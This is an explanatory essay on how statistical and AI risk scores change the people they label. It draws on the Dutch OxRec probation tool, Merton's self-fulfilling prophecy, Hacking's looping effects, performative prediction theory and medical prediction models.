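# How AI scores and labels change the people they classify

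## What it means for a machine to classify a person

Machine classification of people is the use of a statistical model, now often built with AI, to sort people by something nobody can observe directly, such as how likely they are to repay a loan, commit another crime or drop out of school, or how clever or conscientious they are. Lenders, courts, employers, schools and welfare offices all do it. The model takes recorded facts about a person and returns a score, which usually estimates the probability of an outcome or the amount of a trait. Someone chooses a cut-off, and a person whose score passes it gets a label such as "high risk". Officials then treat the person according to the label.

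Disputes about such systems mostly concern accuracy and fairness. Long before computers did the sorting, sociologists were also asking how a label affects the person who gets it. The label might change how a teacher, a judge or the labeled person behaves, and so change the outcome that the model was supposed only to predict. A label effect is the difference a label makes to a person's outcome, apart from anything the label correctly detected.

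### From answers to a label

Dutch probation officers, for example, advise judges about suspects and convicted offenders. In 2018 they began using OxRec, a tool from Oxford University that estimates whether a person will offend again. In February 2026 the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security published *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), a critical inquiry into OxRec and three similar tools. The probation service then announced that it would suspend its use of OxRec, according to the Inspectorate's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026).

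Classification starts with a probation officer, who answers thirteen multiple-choice questions about the person's age, sex, past offences, drug use, income, neighbourhood and so on. These answers already involve some interpretation. The developers fitted the model to records of Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, in which anyone with four hours' paid work a month counted as employed. Dutch officers also count volunteer work and looking after one's children as employment. The Inspectorate found that the definitions had changed in this way for eleven of the thirteen questions.

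Each answer has a weight, and the software combines the weights into a probability that the person will reoffend within one year and within two. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, the official public description of the tool, lists the cut-offs. For any new offence within two years, a probability below 30% is "low", 30 to 49% is "medium" and 50% or more is "high". For a violent offence, "high" starts at 30%. The officer compares the result with their own assessment and writes a report for the prosecutor and the judge. The report might recommend a partly suspended sentence on condition that the person accepts treatment and doesn't drink alcohol.

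A cut-off discards information. People with estimated risks of 49% and 50% get different labels, although their estimates are nearly identical, while people at 30% and 49% get the same one. The same label can also mean different things on different tools. For men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, the service also uses STATIC-99R, on which "high" begins at 19.6%. So a 20% chance of reoffending is "high" on STATIC-99R, "medium" for violence on OxRec and "low" for crime in general on OxRec. The difference may be justified, since a 20% chance of a rape is much worse than a 20% chance of shoplifting. But "high" then reflects a judgment about how much risk is tolerable as well as an estimate of the risk, and officers who use STATIC-99R see only the label.

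Evaluators check scores in two ways. They first check calibration, which means that about 30% of the people who score 30% go on to have the outcome, and likewise at every other level. When a validation study showed that OxRec overestimated risk among Dutch offenders, its developer lowered everyone's score in the same way. But a model that gave everyone the base rate, the share of the population that has the outcome, would be perfectly calibrated and useless for telling people apart. Evaluators therefore also check how well the scores separate people who reoffend from people who don't, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin and 1 is perfect. OxRec reached 0.75 in Sweden and 0.68 in the Netherlands, a level that the Inspectorate classes as "limited".

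### Risks and traits

OxRec produces a risk score. The same officers also use SCIL, a screening test for mild intellectual disability, which the Algorithm Register listed as in use in December 2025. It has fourteen questions, and if a person scores fewer than 20 points, the officer suspects an IQ between 50 and 85. This is a trait prediction, which estimates what someone is like rather than whether an event will happen. The result is meant to help officers support the person, by asking shorter and more concrete questions or arranging extra guidance during community service.

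Mistakes in a risk score are easier to find than mistakes in a trait score. A prediction about reoffending within two years can be checked after that time against whether the police have caught the person again, though the person may have reoffended without being caught. A trait score has no such date, and the natural check on a low SCIL result is a fuller intelligence test, which produces another score. People also tend to describe risks as traits in ordinary speech, so that someone with a 52% chance of reoffending within two years becomes "a high-risk offender".

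Some critics reject the whole enterprise. Birhane (2021) argues in *Automating Ambiguity* that precise prediction of complex human behaviour is impossible in principle. People who build risk scores could accept much of this, since giving a probability already acknowledges imprecision. It then matters whether the people who use the score in court still treat it as imprecise.

### How confidence grows along the chain

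In the Dutch case, the Inspectorate found 97 published court judgments that mentioned an OxRec estimate. They gave the category, but only a few also gave the percentage. Probation officers were told in a podcast that their own judgement was about as reliable as tossing a coin, and training material encouraged them in some situations to adopt the tool's result over their own. The Inspectorate interviewed five officers and heard that OxRec weighed as heavily as their own assessment and could settle a doubtful case, though some added that they could certainly depart from it. In 2023 and 2024 officers used the tool about 43,500 times a year, and their final judgement matched its result in 78% of cases.

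That last figure is hard to interpret because the Inspectorate could not establish what officers would have concluded without the tool. They may have deferred to it, or they may have looked at the same facts and reached the same view on their own. The service states in the Algorithm Register that OxRec supports professional judgement without steering it, and that training covers the fact that a high estimate does not make the outcome certain for an individual.

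The tool was not working as designed in any of those years, so the agreement cannot show that it was right. The software swapped the formula for prisoners with the one for people not in prison. It also gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of the 0.571 the developers had published. Using a computer simulation, the Inspectorate estimated that these faults, together with flaws in method, led to the wrong category for general reoffending in about 21% of cases, and that roughly two-thirds of those were too low. The errors began in 2018 and continued until the Inspectorate looked at the code in 2025.

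In some American police work, even less of a score's uncertainty reaches the people who act on it. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026), a commentary, describes an immigration officer's testimony about a raid based on a lead from ELITE, software that rates how likely a target is to be at a given address. The officer did not know what data the rating was based on. The commentary also cites Congressman Bennie Thompson, who said that immigration officials treat an apparent face match as "definitive", to the point that an officer may disregard a birth certificate. If his account of what officials told him is accurate, officers are treating a similarity score as a fact about someone's citizenship.

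### A thousand people

Numbers make the loss easier to see. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 5% will have some outcome, such as committing a serious offence. A model correctly flags 80% of those 50 people and wrongly flags 10% of the other 950.

| | Will have the outcome | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

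The model flags 135 people and is correct about 40 of them, or 30%. The file says "high risk" for all 135.

The label is informative even though it is wrong about seven in ten of the people it flags. Of the 865 people who were not flagged, only 10 have the outcome, a little over 1%, so a flagged person is about 25 times as likely to have it. Most flags are wrong because the base rate is low, and the 950 people without the outcome offer far more chances for a false alarm than the 50 people with it offer for a hit. With a base rate of 20% and the same error rates, the model would flag 240 people and be correct about 160 of them.

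Real tools have produced similar figures. In *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) followed more than 7,000 people who had been arrested in one Florida county and scored by a commercial tool. Of those the tool predicted would commit a violent crime, 20% did so within two years. Of those it predicted would commit a crime of any kind, including minor offences, 61% did so in the same period. The tool's maker, Northpointe, disputed the analysis.

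### A false belief that comes true

The table rests on the assumption that the group of 50 people is fixed in advance, so that labelling 135 people and acting on the label cannot add anyone to the group or remove anyone from it.

The sociologist Robert Merton made the classic argument against assuming this in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He imagined a solvent bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that it is insolvent, and depositors queue to withdraw their savings. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so the bank fails. For Merton, a self-fulfilling prophecy starts as a false belief and leads people to act in a way that makes it true. Believers can then cite the bank's failure as proof that they were right all along, a situation Merton called a "reign of error".

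Merton's main subject was race. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, saying they were strikebreakers. Shut out of the unions and most jobs, many Black workers took jobs with employers facing strikes. As evidence that the exclusion had come first, Merton pointed out that Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared in industries where the unions had since admitted Black members.

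Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, tightened the definition. The belief must cause the behaviour that causes the outcome, so that a different belief would have led to a different outcome, and at least some of the people involved must think their belief merely reflected the facts. By this standard, Biggs doubts another of Merton's examples, the claim that whites denied Black children a decent education because they believed the children were less intelligent. If the belief was an excuse for hatred, correcting it would have changed nothing. Similarly, an institution may cite a score to justify a decision it would have made anyway, in which case the score did not cause the harm.

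Bank runs are a poor example of the self-fulfilling prophecy Merton used them to illustrate. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, used language models to search old newspapers and found 3,984 runs on American banks between 1863 and 1934. Sound banks did suffer runs, but the strongest seldom failed. Newspapers blamed misinformation or confusion for 53 of the runs, which closely match Merton's scenario. Only 11% of those runs ended in failure, and the banks that failed were weak or fraudulent. Healthy banks survived by borrowing from other banks, raising money from their owners, or suspending withdrawals, often while examiners checked the books.

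A false belief can be widespread and still fail to come true if its target can refute it, as when a bank opens its books to disprove a rumor about its finances. People facing an official label may have fewer means of refuting it. A defendant, for example, cannot show the judge how they will behave over the next two years. Biggs notes that false beliefs last longest where the believer has power over the person concerned, or where that person accepts the believer's expertise. Both conditions are common in courtrooms and schools.

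### Three routes from a label to a life

A wrong classification might still produce a real difference between people through belief, institutional action or changes in behaviour.

Belief includes what the person comes to think of themselves and what others come to expect of them. A pupil may accept a low estimate of their ability, and a teacher may accept it even if the pupil does not. Institutional action can affect the pupil even if neither of them accepts the estimate. A pupil who gets easier material learns less of the harder material, even if they have never heard of the score. Changes in behaviour are what the person does in response, such as studying less because the effort looks pointless. The routes overlap, since a belief often has its effect through behaviour, and an institution can change behaviour by changing what it rewards.

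The changes that a classification causes in people need not make its prediction come true. A pupil predicted to fail may work harder out of defiance, and an offender predicted to reoffend may stay out of trouble because the resulting treatment worked. Merton called a prediction that defeats itself in this way a "suicidal prophecy". Philosophers use the term "looping effect" when a classification changes people and those changes then force a revision of the category, which may also happen here.

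Comparing people who have a label with people who don't cannot show whether the label had an effect, because the two groups may have differed already. Banks that suffered runs failed far more often than other banks, but Correia and colleagues found that weak finances made both the run and the failure more likely. In the table, the label has had no effect on anyone, yet 30% of flagged people have the outcome against 1% of the rest, because the system flagged people who were already more likely to have it.

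Now suppose that the label does do harm, and that 19 of the 95 wrongly flagged people have the outcome because of how others treated them. The number of flagged people with the outcome rises from 40 to 59, or 44% of the 135. An auditor who checked the predictions against the records would conclude that the model was more accurate than it had been on paper, and could not tell from the files which 19 people the label had harmed. To detect the harm, the auditor would have to estimate how flagged people would have fared without the label, for instance by looking at what happened to people who scored just below the cut-off.

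## How classifications and people change each other

A "high risk" label may change some of the people who get it while the label stays the same. The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking spent more than twenty years studying cases in which the category changed too, which he called the "looping effect." Psychiatrists would describe a disorder, patients would come to fit the description and then go beyond it, and the psychiatrists would have to revise the description.

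In his lecture *Kinds of People* (2006), he paired looping with "making up people", the idea that a new scientific classification can create a new way to be a person. To avoid suggesting that scientists invent conditions out of nothing, he separated two claims about multiple personality, a disorder in which a patient appears to have several distinct personalities. Claim A is that there were no multiple personalities in 1955 and many in 1985. Claim B is that multiple personality was not a way to be a person in 1955. Nobody then understood themselves or dealt with friends, employers and counsellors in those terms, but by 1985 people did.

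Hacking distinguished two claims about multiple personality disorder. The first is that nobody had it in 1955 but many people did in 1985. The second is that it was not a way for people to experience themselves and live in society in 1955, but had become one by 1985. Psychiatrists who believe in the disorder reject the first claim because they think undiagnosed cases existed in 1955. Sceptics reject it because they think there were no real cases in 1985 either. Both can accept the second claim, which is all Hacking meant by "making up people". He thought a similar claim was true of high-functioning autism, which plainly existed before it was diagnosed. A diagnosis can accurately describe a real condition and also create a new way of living with it.

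### Multiple personality

Hacking analysed such cases through five elements: a classification, people, institutions, knowledge and experts. Here the classification was the diagnosis, which a few psychiatrists began to make around 1970 after some sensational cases. The people were patients whom he describes as unhappy or unable to cope. The institutions included clinics, a society with annual meetings, weekend courses for therapists and the afternoon talk shows of Oprah Winfrey and Geraldo Rivera. By knowledge he meant what these institutions taught as fact, true or not, for example that early sexual abuse causes the disorder and that 5% of the population has it. The experts were the professionals who produced this knowledge, judged it and used it on patients.

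The first patients had two or three personalities, as their psychiatrists expected. Therapists then began drawing out more as part of the treatment. Within a decade the average was 17, and psychiatrists had added the larger numbers to the standard symptoms. Therapists also taught that the condition was caused by abuse whose memory patients had repressed. Patients then recovered memories of abuse, which seemed to confirm the theory. In 1986 Hacking wrote that there could never be "split bars" for people with the diagnosis, as there were gay bars for gay people, but in 1991 he visited one. Psychiatrists later renamed the condition dissociative identity disorder and stopped expecting patients to have a set of separate personalities, and patients stopped presenting them.

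This evidence is historical rather than experimental. A believer could say that therapists found many personalities when they looked for many and fewer when they stopped looking, and the numbers alone are not enough to refute that. The bar is better evidence for claim B because people there organised their social lives around the diagnosis, outside the clinic.

Hacking uses the five elements to avoid implying that a name changes people by itself. He describes a doctor in Ontario whose patient announced that she had multiple personality. The doctor asked for her health insurance card and said that only the person named on it was in treatment. Hacking thought that such a patient would become a very different kind of person under this doctor than under one who believed in multiple personality.

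Dutch probation scoring has the same five elements. "High risk" is the classification, offenders are the people, and the probation service and the courts are the institutions. The experts are the tool's developers and the officers who use it. The knowledge includes the validation studies and what officers heard in the podcast about their own judgement. Hacking noticed that administrative criteria can come to define what they were supposed to detect. Schools use criteria to find autistic children who need special services, and those criteria then help determine what counts as autism.

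### The argument for moving targets

Hacking had earlier called categories like multiple personality "interactive kinds", in contrast to "indifferent kinds" such as quarks, which behave the same whatever physicists call them. In the 2006 lecture he "utterly" rejected the idea that interactive kinds form a distinct class. He had modelled the term on "natural kinds", the philosophers' name for groupings such as gold or horses that supposedly exist whatever anyone thinks of them, and he had decided that natural kinds were not a clear class either. The term "interactive kind" is still useful for a category whose members can change because of it, as long as nobody assumes that such categories form a distinct class.

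He kept the claim that kinds of people are "moving targets". Tsou (2025), in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, reconstructs the reasoning behind it in four steps:

1. People are aware of how others classify them, and they change in response.
2. Classifications in the human sciences therefore change the experience and behaviour of the people they cover.
3. Experts must revise these classifications to keep up with the changes.
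4. Kinds of people are therefore inherently unstable.

Tsou accepts the first two steps but denies that the third follows. A revision is necessary only if a significant number of people in the category change in the same way and the change affects the definition or the accepted picture of the category. If people respond to a label in many different ways, experts may have nothing to revise.

HIV is a clear case of a classification that doesn't loop. A positive test may frighten someone or expose them to stigma, but doctors define the infection by a virus, and these reactions don't change what the virus is. Predictions about which drugs will work also stay reliable. Doctors may still revise the category when they discover something new about the disease, but that isn't looping.

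Depression is a harder test, because doctors diagnose it largely from what patients feel and report. Tsou cites a large cross-cultural study that found a common core of sadness, joylessness, anxiety and lack of energy. Beyond that core, patients in China more often report headaches and dizziness, while Western patients more often report guilt. Tsou suggests that looping can create such subtypes without changing the core. This is plausible, but the study does not show that looping took place, because cultures could differ in how they express misery even if psychiatric categories had no effect.

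Tsou grants that Hacking may have meant only that some classifications need revising, and Hacking warns in his lecture that no two cases will be alike. This weaker claim avoids the objection, but it doesn't support the general conclusion that kinds of people are moving targets, so someone has to check each category separately.

Checking a risk label starts with what the people given that label have in common. People labelled "high risk of reoffending" don't share a single underlying cause, as people with a viral disease do. Hacking borrowed a distinction from John Stuart Mill, who observed that horses have countless features in common besides being horses, while white things have little in common except being white. People who score above a cut-off are more like the white things, but officials and journalists easily talk about them as if they were a species. When France introduced a guaranteed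 minimum income, the RMI, people began to call its recipients "RMIstes" and to treat them as a distinct kind of person.

### Do only people loop?

Classification has changed even cannabis plants and wolves, which are unaware of it. Cooper (2004), in *Why Hacking is wrong about human kinds*, describes how growers moved marijuana to hidden sites and bred much stronger strains after governments classed it as an illegal drug. Tsou adds that botanists then had to fit the new varieties into their classification, and that they disagree about whether cannabis is one species or several. Khalidi (2009), in *Interactive Kinds*, gives the example of dogs. People picked out the tamer wolves and bred from them, the descendants became tamer still, and people eventually needed a new name for the animal and then names for its breeds.

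Hacking had already answered a similar objection about microbes by saying that they are unaware of what people are doing to them. He wrote of tuberculosis bacteria that "it is the vaccine that kills, not our words". Khalidi replies that words alone did not produce multiple personality either, since therapists had to act on them. Cooper concedes that only human kinds respond to ideas about themselves, but points out that only bacteria respond to antibiotics. Hacking would need to show why responding to ideas matters more.

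Allen (2018), in *Kinds behaving badly*, agrees that loops occur outside human life but argues that people can change in ways that plants and animals cannot. Her argument starts from Ug, a caveman Cooper invented to show that intentions don't require language. Ug bangs flints together to make music, not fire, though he has no words for either. Allen replies that he must still be able to tell music from fire, which is already a form of classification. A new classification can therefore make new intentions possible. For example, someone who learns that others see them as a problem drinker can respond by seeking help, hiding the drinking or drinking more.

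Knowing their label can also lead people to be wrong about themselves. Allen imagines three people in a category whose members typically have some trait, such as distress at changes of routine. Clara has the trait. Beth doesn't, and doesn't think she does. Alice doesn't have it either, but she believes she does because it is typical of the category, so she keeps rigidly to her routine to avoid distress she would never have felt. Observers take her behaviour as typical, and if enough people make Alice's mistake, experts will add that behaviour to the description of the category. Objects don't change in this way, so a 4-kilogram table still behaves like one if someone records its weight as 5 kilograms.

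People can also fake how they behave, as some girls with autism do when they hide their symptoms at school, which changes what teachers and doctors see. The Alice thought experiment shows only that a false belief about oneself could produce real behaviour, not how often it does. It is still a good model of how a wrongly flagged person might come to resemble people who were correctly flagged.

### Categories that stay put

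*Capricious Kinds* (Laimann, 2018) argues that stable categories can mislead researchers even more than the unstable ones that most of this dispute is about. It divides many categories of people into a base kind, the features that define the category, and a status kind, the social position people occupy once others recognise them as members. For "unemployed", the base kind is having no paid work and being available for it, and the status kind includes stigma. Researchers who studied why unemployed people have worse health looked mainly at money, lack of structure and lack of social contact. Some evidence suggests that stigma also harms health, and researchers who overlook it will miss a possible remedy.

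The status can destabilise a category. In an example Laimann takes from Hacking, the psychiatrists who introduced the diagnosis of schizophrenia regarded hearing voices as a minor symptom, so patients reported it freely. About thirty years later, psychiatrists found the symptom throughout the diagnosed population and made it a major criterion. As people began trying to avoid the diagnosis, patients stopped reporting voices, and psychiatrists gave the symptom less weight again.

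The status can also stabilise a category. Societies that believed men and women differed by nature in character and ability raised them differently, then took the resulting differences as proof of that belief. Laimann calls destabilising feedback transparent, because people who don't fit the category force experts to notice their misunderstanding, and stabilising feedback opaque, because the category appears to work. A self-fulfilling risk score would be opaque in this way, so its users would see no reason to revise it.

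Laimann calls these kinds "capricious" because their members can behave in ways that existing theory gives no reason to expect. Their behavior is hard to predict partly because statuses change unpredictably. For example, historians can debate why the 1969 Stonewall riots in New York led to a movement that transformed the social position of gay people, but they can't rerun the event to find out.

Ron Mallon is more optimistic about stable knowledge of such categories in *The Construction of Human Kinds* (2016). He argues that when beliefs about a group become widespread, they produce an entrenched social role. In *Social roles and reification* (2016), he describes social roles as widespread understandings of a group's properties, rights, duties and restraints. According to Laimann's summary of his account, people may come to fit a role deliberately, because it makes some options stand out.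 They may also do so automatically, or because others have built the role into institutions and physical surroundings. Mallon expects stabilising feedback to be more common and more powerful than destabilising feedback, so researchers can often learn about a category faster than its members change.

In *Social Construction, HPC Kinds, and the Projectability of Human Categories*, Tsou objects that social mechanisms are not enough for reliable predictions about a category, which depend on natural mechanisms such as biological ones. This looks too strict for a court or a lender, because a two-year forecast requires social arrangements to last only two years, and they often do. Using the same forecast in another country, or a generation later, is riskier.

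### Scores that people never see

Many people never learn their score, and Hacking gave conflicting answers about whether looping can happen without that knowledge. He excluded microbes because they are unaware, and in the 2006 lecture he said that looping occurs through claim B, which is about how people experience themselves and live with others. But he also allowed that young children and people with severe autism could be part of a loop through their families. Allen explains that a child who doesn't speak may not understand the diagnosis, but adults treat the child differently and may choose a special school, and both can change the child.

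Khalidi concludes that the classified person need not be aware of anything, as long as someone applies the classification and acts on it. This seems right, at least for label effects. A borrower who pays more interest because of a secret score has less money left each month, whether or not they know about the score. Khalidi adds that loops tend to run within a lifetime when the classified are aware, and over generations otherwise. That fits dogs, but a lender can raise the price of a loan overnight even if the borrower doesn't know about the score.

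Some classifications are more secret than others. A defendant may not know about a score, but a judge who has read it may still expect the worst. In other systems, nobody thinks about the category. Suppose a lender uses software to sort applicants by their spending patterns and charges those in cluster 14 a higher rate. The cluster has no name, its members have never heard of it, and no employee could say what they have in common. The higher payments push some of them into default, and the lender's records then show that cluster 14 is risky.

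The case of cluster 14 involves a classification, people and an institution, but no experts on the cluster and hardly any knowledge about it beyond a default rate. The cluster has no social role in Mallon's sense, because a role depends on widespread beliefs. Nobody lives as a member of cluster 14, so the software has not made up a kind of person, and if looping requires claim B, no loop can occur. On Khalidi's broader account a loop can occur, just as the people who first bred tame wolves produced dogs even though they may have had no explicit concept of tameness.

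If an analyst named the cluster "impulse spenders", staff could form expectations about its members, and customers who heard the name could begin to see themselves that way.

### When retraining revises the category

In Hacking's cases, the loop closes when experts notice that people no longer fit a description and rewrite it. Engineers can also close the loop by retraining a model on newer records, even if they don't notice that people have changed. If the old labels changed the people in those records, the new weights may reflect the change, while the label keeps its name and cut-off. "High risk" may then cover different people for different reasons without anyone having decided to change its meaning.

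Philosophers could disagree about whether retraining a model counts as revising a category. Khalidi treats a change in who falls under a concept as a relatively minor revision, even when beliefs about the category stay the same. By that standard, retraining can complete a loop. Laimann describes the second half of the loop as a change in how the people in charge understand the category, so someone would have to examine the new weights and learn from them. The difference is small for the people with the label, because the lender or court acts on the new scores either way.

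Retraining can also change a model when the people it classifies have not changed. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) draws on 27 papers about automated decisions and distinguishes five types of feedback loop. In one type, the sampling loop, decisions affect who is assessed later. If a lender's refusals discourage people in one district from applying, the next set of records will include fewer of them, and the scores may shift even though every borrower behaves as before. An auditor therefore cannot infer from a change in the model's weights that its labels changed anyone.

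A label's effects on people could also build up for years without changing the category. For example, OxRec's weights came from Swedish records, so the label's effects on Dutch offenders don't change those weights.

### Conforming and resisting

Khalidi distinguishes conforming to a category, which he compares to a self-fulfilling prophecy, from resisting it, which is more like a self-defeating one. Neither response determines whether the category itself changes. Conformity usually leaves a category as it was, since the people in it now fit better, but the patients with 17 personalities conformed so thoroughly that psychiatrists had to revise the diagnosis.

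Someone can also end up conforming to a label while trying to resist it. Laimann describes a person labeled a criminal who resolves to obey the law but is no longer eligible for many jobs, which makes illegal income more tempting. A study that counted only reoffences would measure the net effect of the resolve and the lost jobs, and the average could be near zero even if both had large effects in opposite directions.

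People can resist a classification by leaving it. In Khalidi's example, a person whom others class as a child abuser rejects the label and changes their behaviour until it no longer applies. The category loses one member but otherwise stays the same. A group can go further and change what the category means. Doctors treated homosexuality as a medical matter from the late nineteenth century, and Hacking thinks gay pride and the movements before it gave gay people back control of the classification. Autistic people have organised in a similar way, and Allen credits them with much of the recent shift from "autistic spectrum disorder" to "autistic spectrum condition".

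A borrower who is predicted to default can prove the prediction wrong by repaying the loan, even without knowing about the prediction. Changing what a category means takes a group of people who know they are in it. Gay people could find one another under a shared name, but people whom a model assigns to "cluster 14" have no way to find one another and don't know there is anything to contest.

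## How acting on a prediction changes what it predicted

A lender that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a mathematical theory of such predictions. It calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it was supposed to predict. A weather forecast is not performative, because acting on it doesn't change the weather. The term comes from the philosophy of language, where "I apologise" is a performative utterance because saying it carries out the apology.

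Long before machine learning, economists worried that forecasts could change the outcomes they predicted. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because people who heard a forecast could react in ways that made it wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a forecast could account for these reactions and still be right. They did not show how to find such a forecast efficiently, but *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) later did.

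### Retraining until the scores stop moving

An institution trains a model on old records and starts using it. This changes people's outcomes, so the model no longer fits them, and the institution retrains it on newer records. The retrained model then changes outcomes again. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), describes this as a repeating cycle of two steps, training and reaction.

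Three formulas express the theory. Let m be a model, D(m) the records that result when an institution uses m, and Error(m, D) the average error of m on a set of records D.

- Retraining: the next model is the m with the smallest Error(m, D(current model)).
- Stable point: a model s is stable if s itself is the m with the smallest Error(m, D(s)).
- Optimal model: the m with the smallest Error(m, D(m)).

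At a stable point, retraining returns the same model, because no other model fits the records better. But those records exist only because the institution used that model. A different model would have produced different records, and might have fitted those better than the stable model fits its own. The third formula takes this into account. An engineer can confirm that a model is stable by retraining it once, but confirming that it is optimal is much harder, because it requires knowing what records every other model would have produced.

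Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining approaches a stable point under two main conditions. Small changes to the model must have only small effects on people, and the error must rise steeply enough as the model moves away from the best fit. Otherwise, retraining may keep changing the scores indefinitely.

### Two groups that start out the same

Suppose that two groups each have a 20% risk of some outcome, such as committing an offence, when nobody scores them. Once an agency scores them and acts on the scores, the risk becomes:

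risk = 0.2 + b × score

In the first group, high scores lead to punishment, such as stricter supervision that makes it hard to keep a job. The value of b is 0.5 for this group, so every 10 points on the score add 5 points to the risk. In the second group, high scores lead to help, and b is −0.5, so every 10 points on the score lower the risk by 5 points.

The agency's first model gives everyone a 20% risk, which is correct for people who haven't been scored. Acting on that score raises the punished group's risk to 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 30%. The agency retrains the model, which now gives the group a score of 30%, and acting on that score raises the risk to 35%.

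| Round | Punished group: score | Resulting risk | Helped group: score | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 30% | 35% | 10% | 15% |
| 3 | 35% | 37.5% | 15% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 38.75% | 12.5% | 13.75% |
| Eventually | 40% | 40% | 13.3% | 13.3% |

Each group's score stops changing when it equals the risk it produces. At that point s = 0.2 + b × s, so s = 0.2 / (1 − b), which is 40% for the punished group and about 13% for the helped group.

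Both final scores are calibrated, so an auditor who checked each group separately would find both scores accurate and one group three times as risky as the other. The groups do now differ that much, but they were identical until the agency treated them differently.

Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy starts with a false belief, but the first score in this example was accurate for people who hadn't been scored. An inaccurate first score would lead to the same long-run result. If the punished group's first score were 90%, retraining would lower it to 65%, then 52.5%, and eventually 40%. The agency's response to the scores creates the gap between the groups.

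In the punished group, a false score can be more accurate than the stable one. A common measure of error is the squared gap between the score and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. At the stable score of 40%, this error averages 0.24. If the agency gave everyone a score of zero, the risk would stay at 20% and the error would average 0.20. The score of zero is false, but it makes people's outcomes easier to predict. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the odds of a biased coin move towards whatever the model predicts. The model with the lowest error overstates the bias, because this makes the coin more predictable.

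People's real reactions are more complicated than this linear formula. If b were −1, the helped group's score would alternate between 20% and 0% forever, as might happen if an agency withdrew help whenever it worked. The formula also assumes that people react only to their current score, so the punished group would return to 20% as soon as the agency stopped scoring it. Someone who lost a job or went to prison because of a score would not recover so quickly. Newer versions of the theory let the effects of earlier models persist.

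### When an arbitrary label lasts

Every starting score in the last example leads to the same stable point, but a cut-off can create more than one stable point. Suppose people labelled "high" have a 60% risk because of how others treat them, and people labelled "low" have a 20% risk. The agency labels people "high" if their predicted risk is at least 50%. A clerk tosses a coin to choose the first labels for two identical groups.

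A year later, 60% of the group labelled high have had the outcome, compared with 20% of the other group. The retrained model predicts 60% for the first group and 20% for the second. The cut-off lies between these, so both groups keep their labels, and the same thing happens every year. If the coin had landed the other way, the groups would have had each other's labels and the model would have been just as accurate. The theorem about retraining doesn't rule this out, because moving a score from 49% to 50% raises a person's risk by 40 percentage points.

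The coin toss affects the labels only while the cut-off lies between the two risks that the labels produce. If the agency raised the cut-off to 65%, the group labelled high would fall below it at the next retraining, and its risk would drop to 20%. If the agency lowered the cut-off to 15%, everyone would become high-risk. An agency that kept the cut-off at 50% would not learn either fact from its records, because it would never see how the group labelled high fared under the low label.

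Sometimes no score stays accurate once people act on it. Suppose a school helps every pupil whose predicted risk of dropping out is at least 50%, and that help cuts the risk from 80% to 20%. Any score of 50% or more is then too high, because the pupil gets help, and any lower score is too low, because the pupil doesn't. Perdomo proved that a forecaster can get around such problems by choosing scores partly at random, and can always find scores that pass a wide range of calibration tests chosen in advance. The school's model could give each pupil a score just below or just above 50%, with equal probability. Half the pupils would get help, half of all pupils would drop out, and the scores would be right on average.

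This answers Morgenstern's worry, but a score of about 50% for everyone doesn't distinguish between pupils. Helping everyone would cut the dropout rate to 20%, but no calibrated score could lead to that, because the score would have to be 20%, and pupils who score 20% don't get help. Perdomo similarly concludes that calibrated predictions are always attainable but may explain none of the variation in outcomes and may be undesirable.

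### Medical models that look accurate while doing harm

When a hospital acts on a model's prediction, it can prevent the predicted outcome or bring it about. Fybish and Susnjak (2025) give an example of each in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works. A high predicted risk of readmission may prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient out of hospital. Doctors may also withdraw life-saving treatment because a patient's predicted risk of death is high, and the patient then dies.

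Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) argue in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a hospital may not notice when its model does harm. In their hypothetical example, a hospital wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. It decides to treat only those likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has taken the treatment away from the patients who benefited most.

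Suppose that half the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. When everyone had radiotherapy, 60% of the first group and 40% of the second survived for six months. Without radiotherapy, survival in the second group falls to 20%. The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better, and its score rises from 0.60 to 0.71 on a scale where a coin toss scores 0.5. A hospital that monitored only this score would think the model had improved.

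Checking the model's calibration would reveal the change, because the model still predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours but only 20% of them survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model is calibrated on the old records and remains calibrated once doctors use it, then it has had no effect on outcomes, either because doctors treat patients as they did before or because the changes they made don't affect outcomes. Unchanged calibration therefore means that the model is useless for choosing treatments, even though it may look like a sign of a good model.

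That result concerns a model that nobody has retrained. If the hospital retrained its model, the new version would predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and be calibrated again, like the 40% and 13% scores in the earlier example. Retraining would therefore remove the evidence of harm, which was the gap between the old prediction and the new outcomes.

Hospitals can also make the opposite mistake and drop a useful model because its performance has fallen. Suppose doctors give cholesterol-lowering drugs to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, and the drugs work. High-risk patients then have fewer heart attacks, so the model becomes worse at distinguishing them from low-risk patients, even though using it has saved lives. To interpret a change in performance, the hospital has to know whom it treated before it started using the model.

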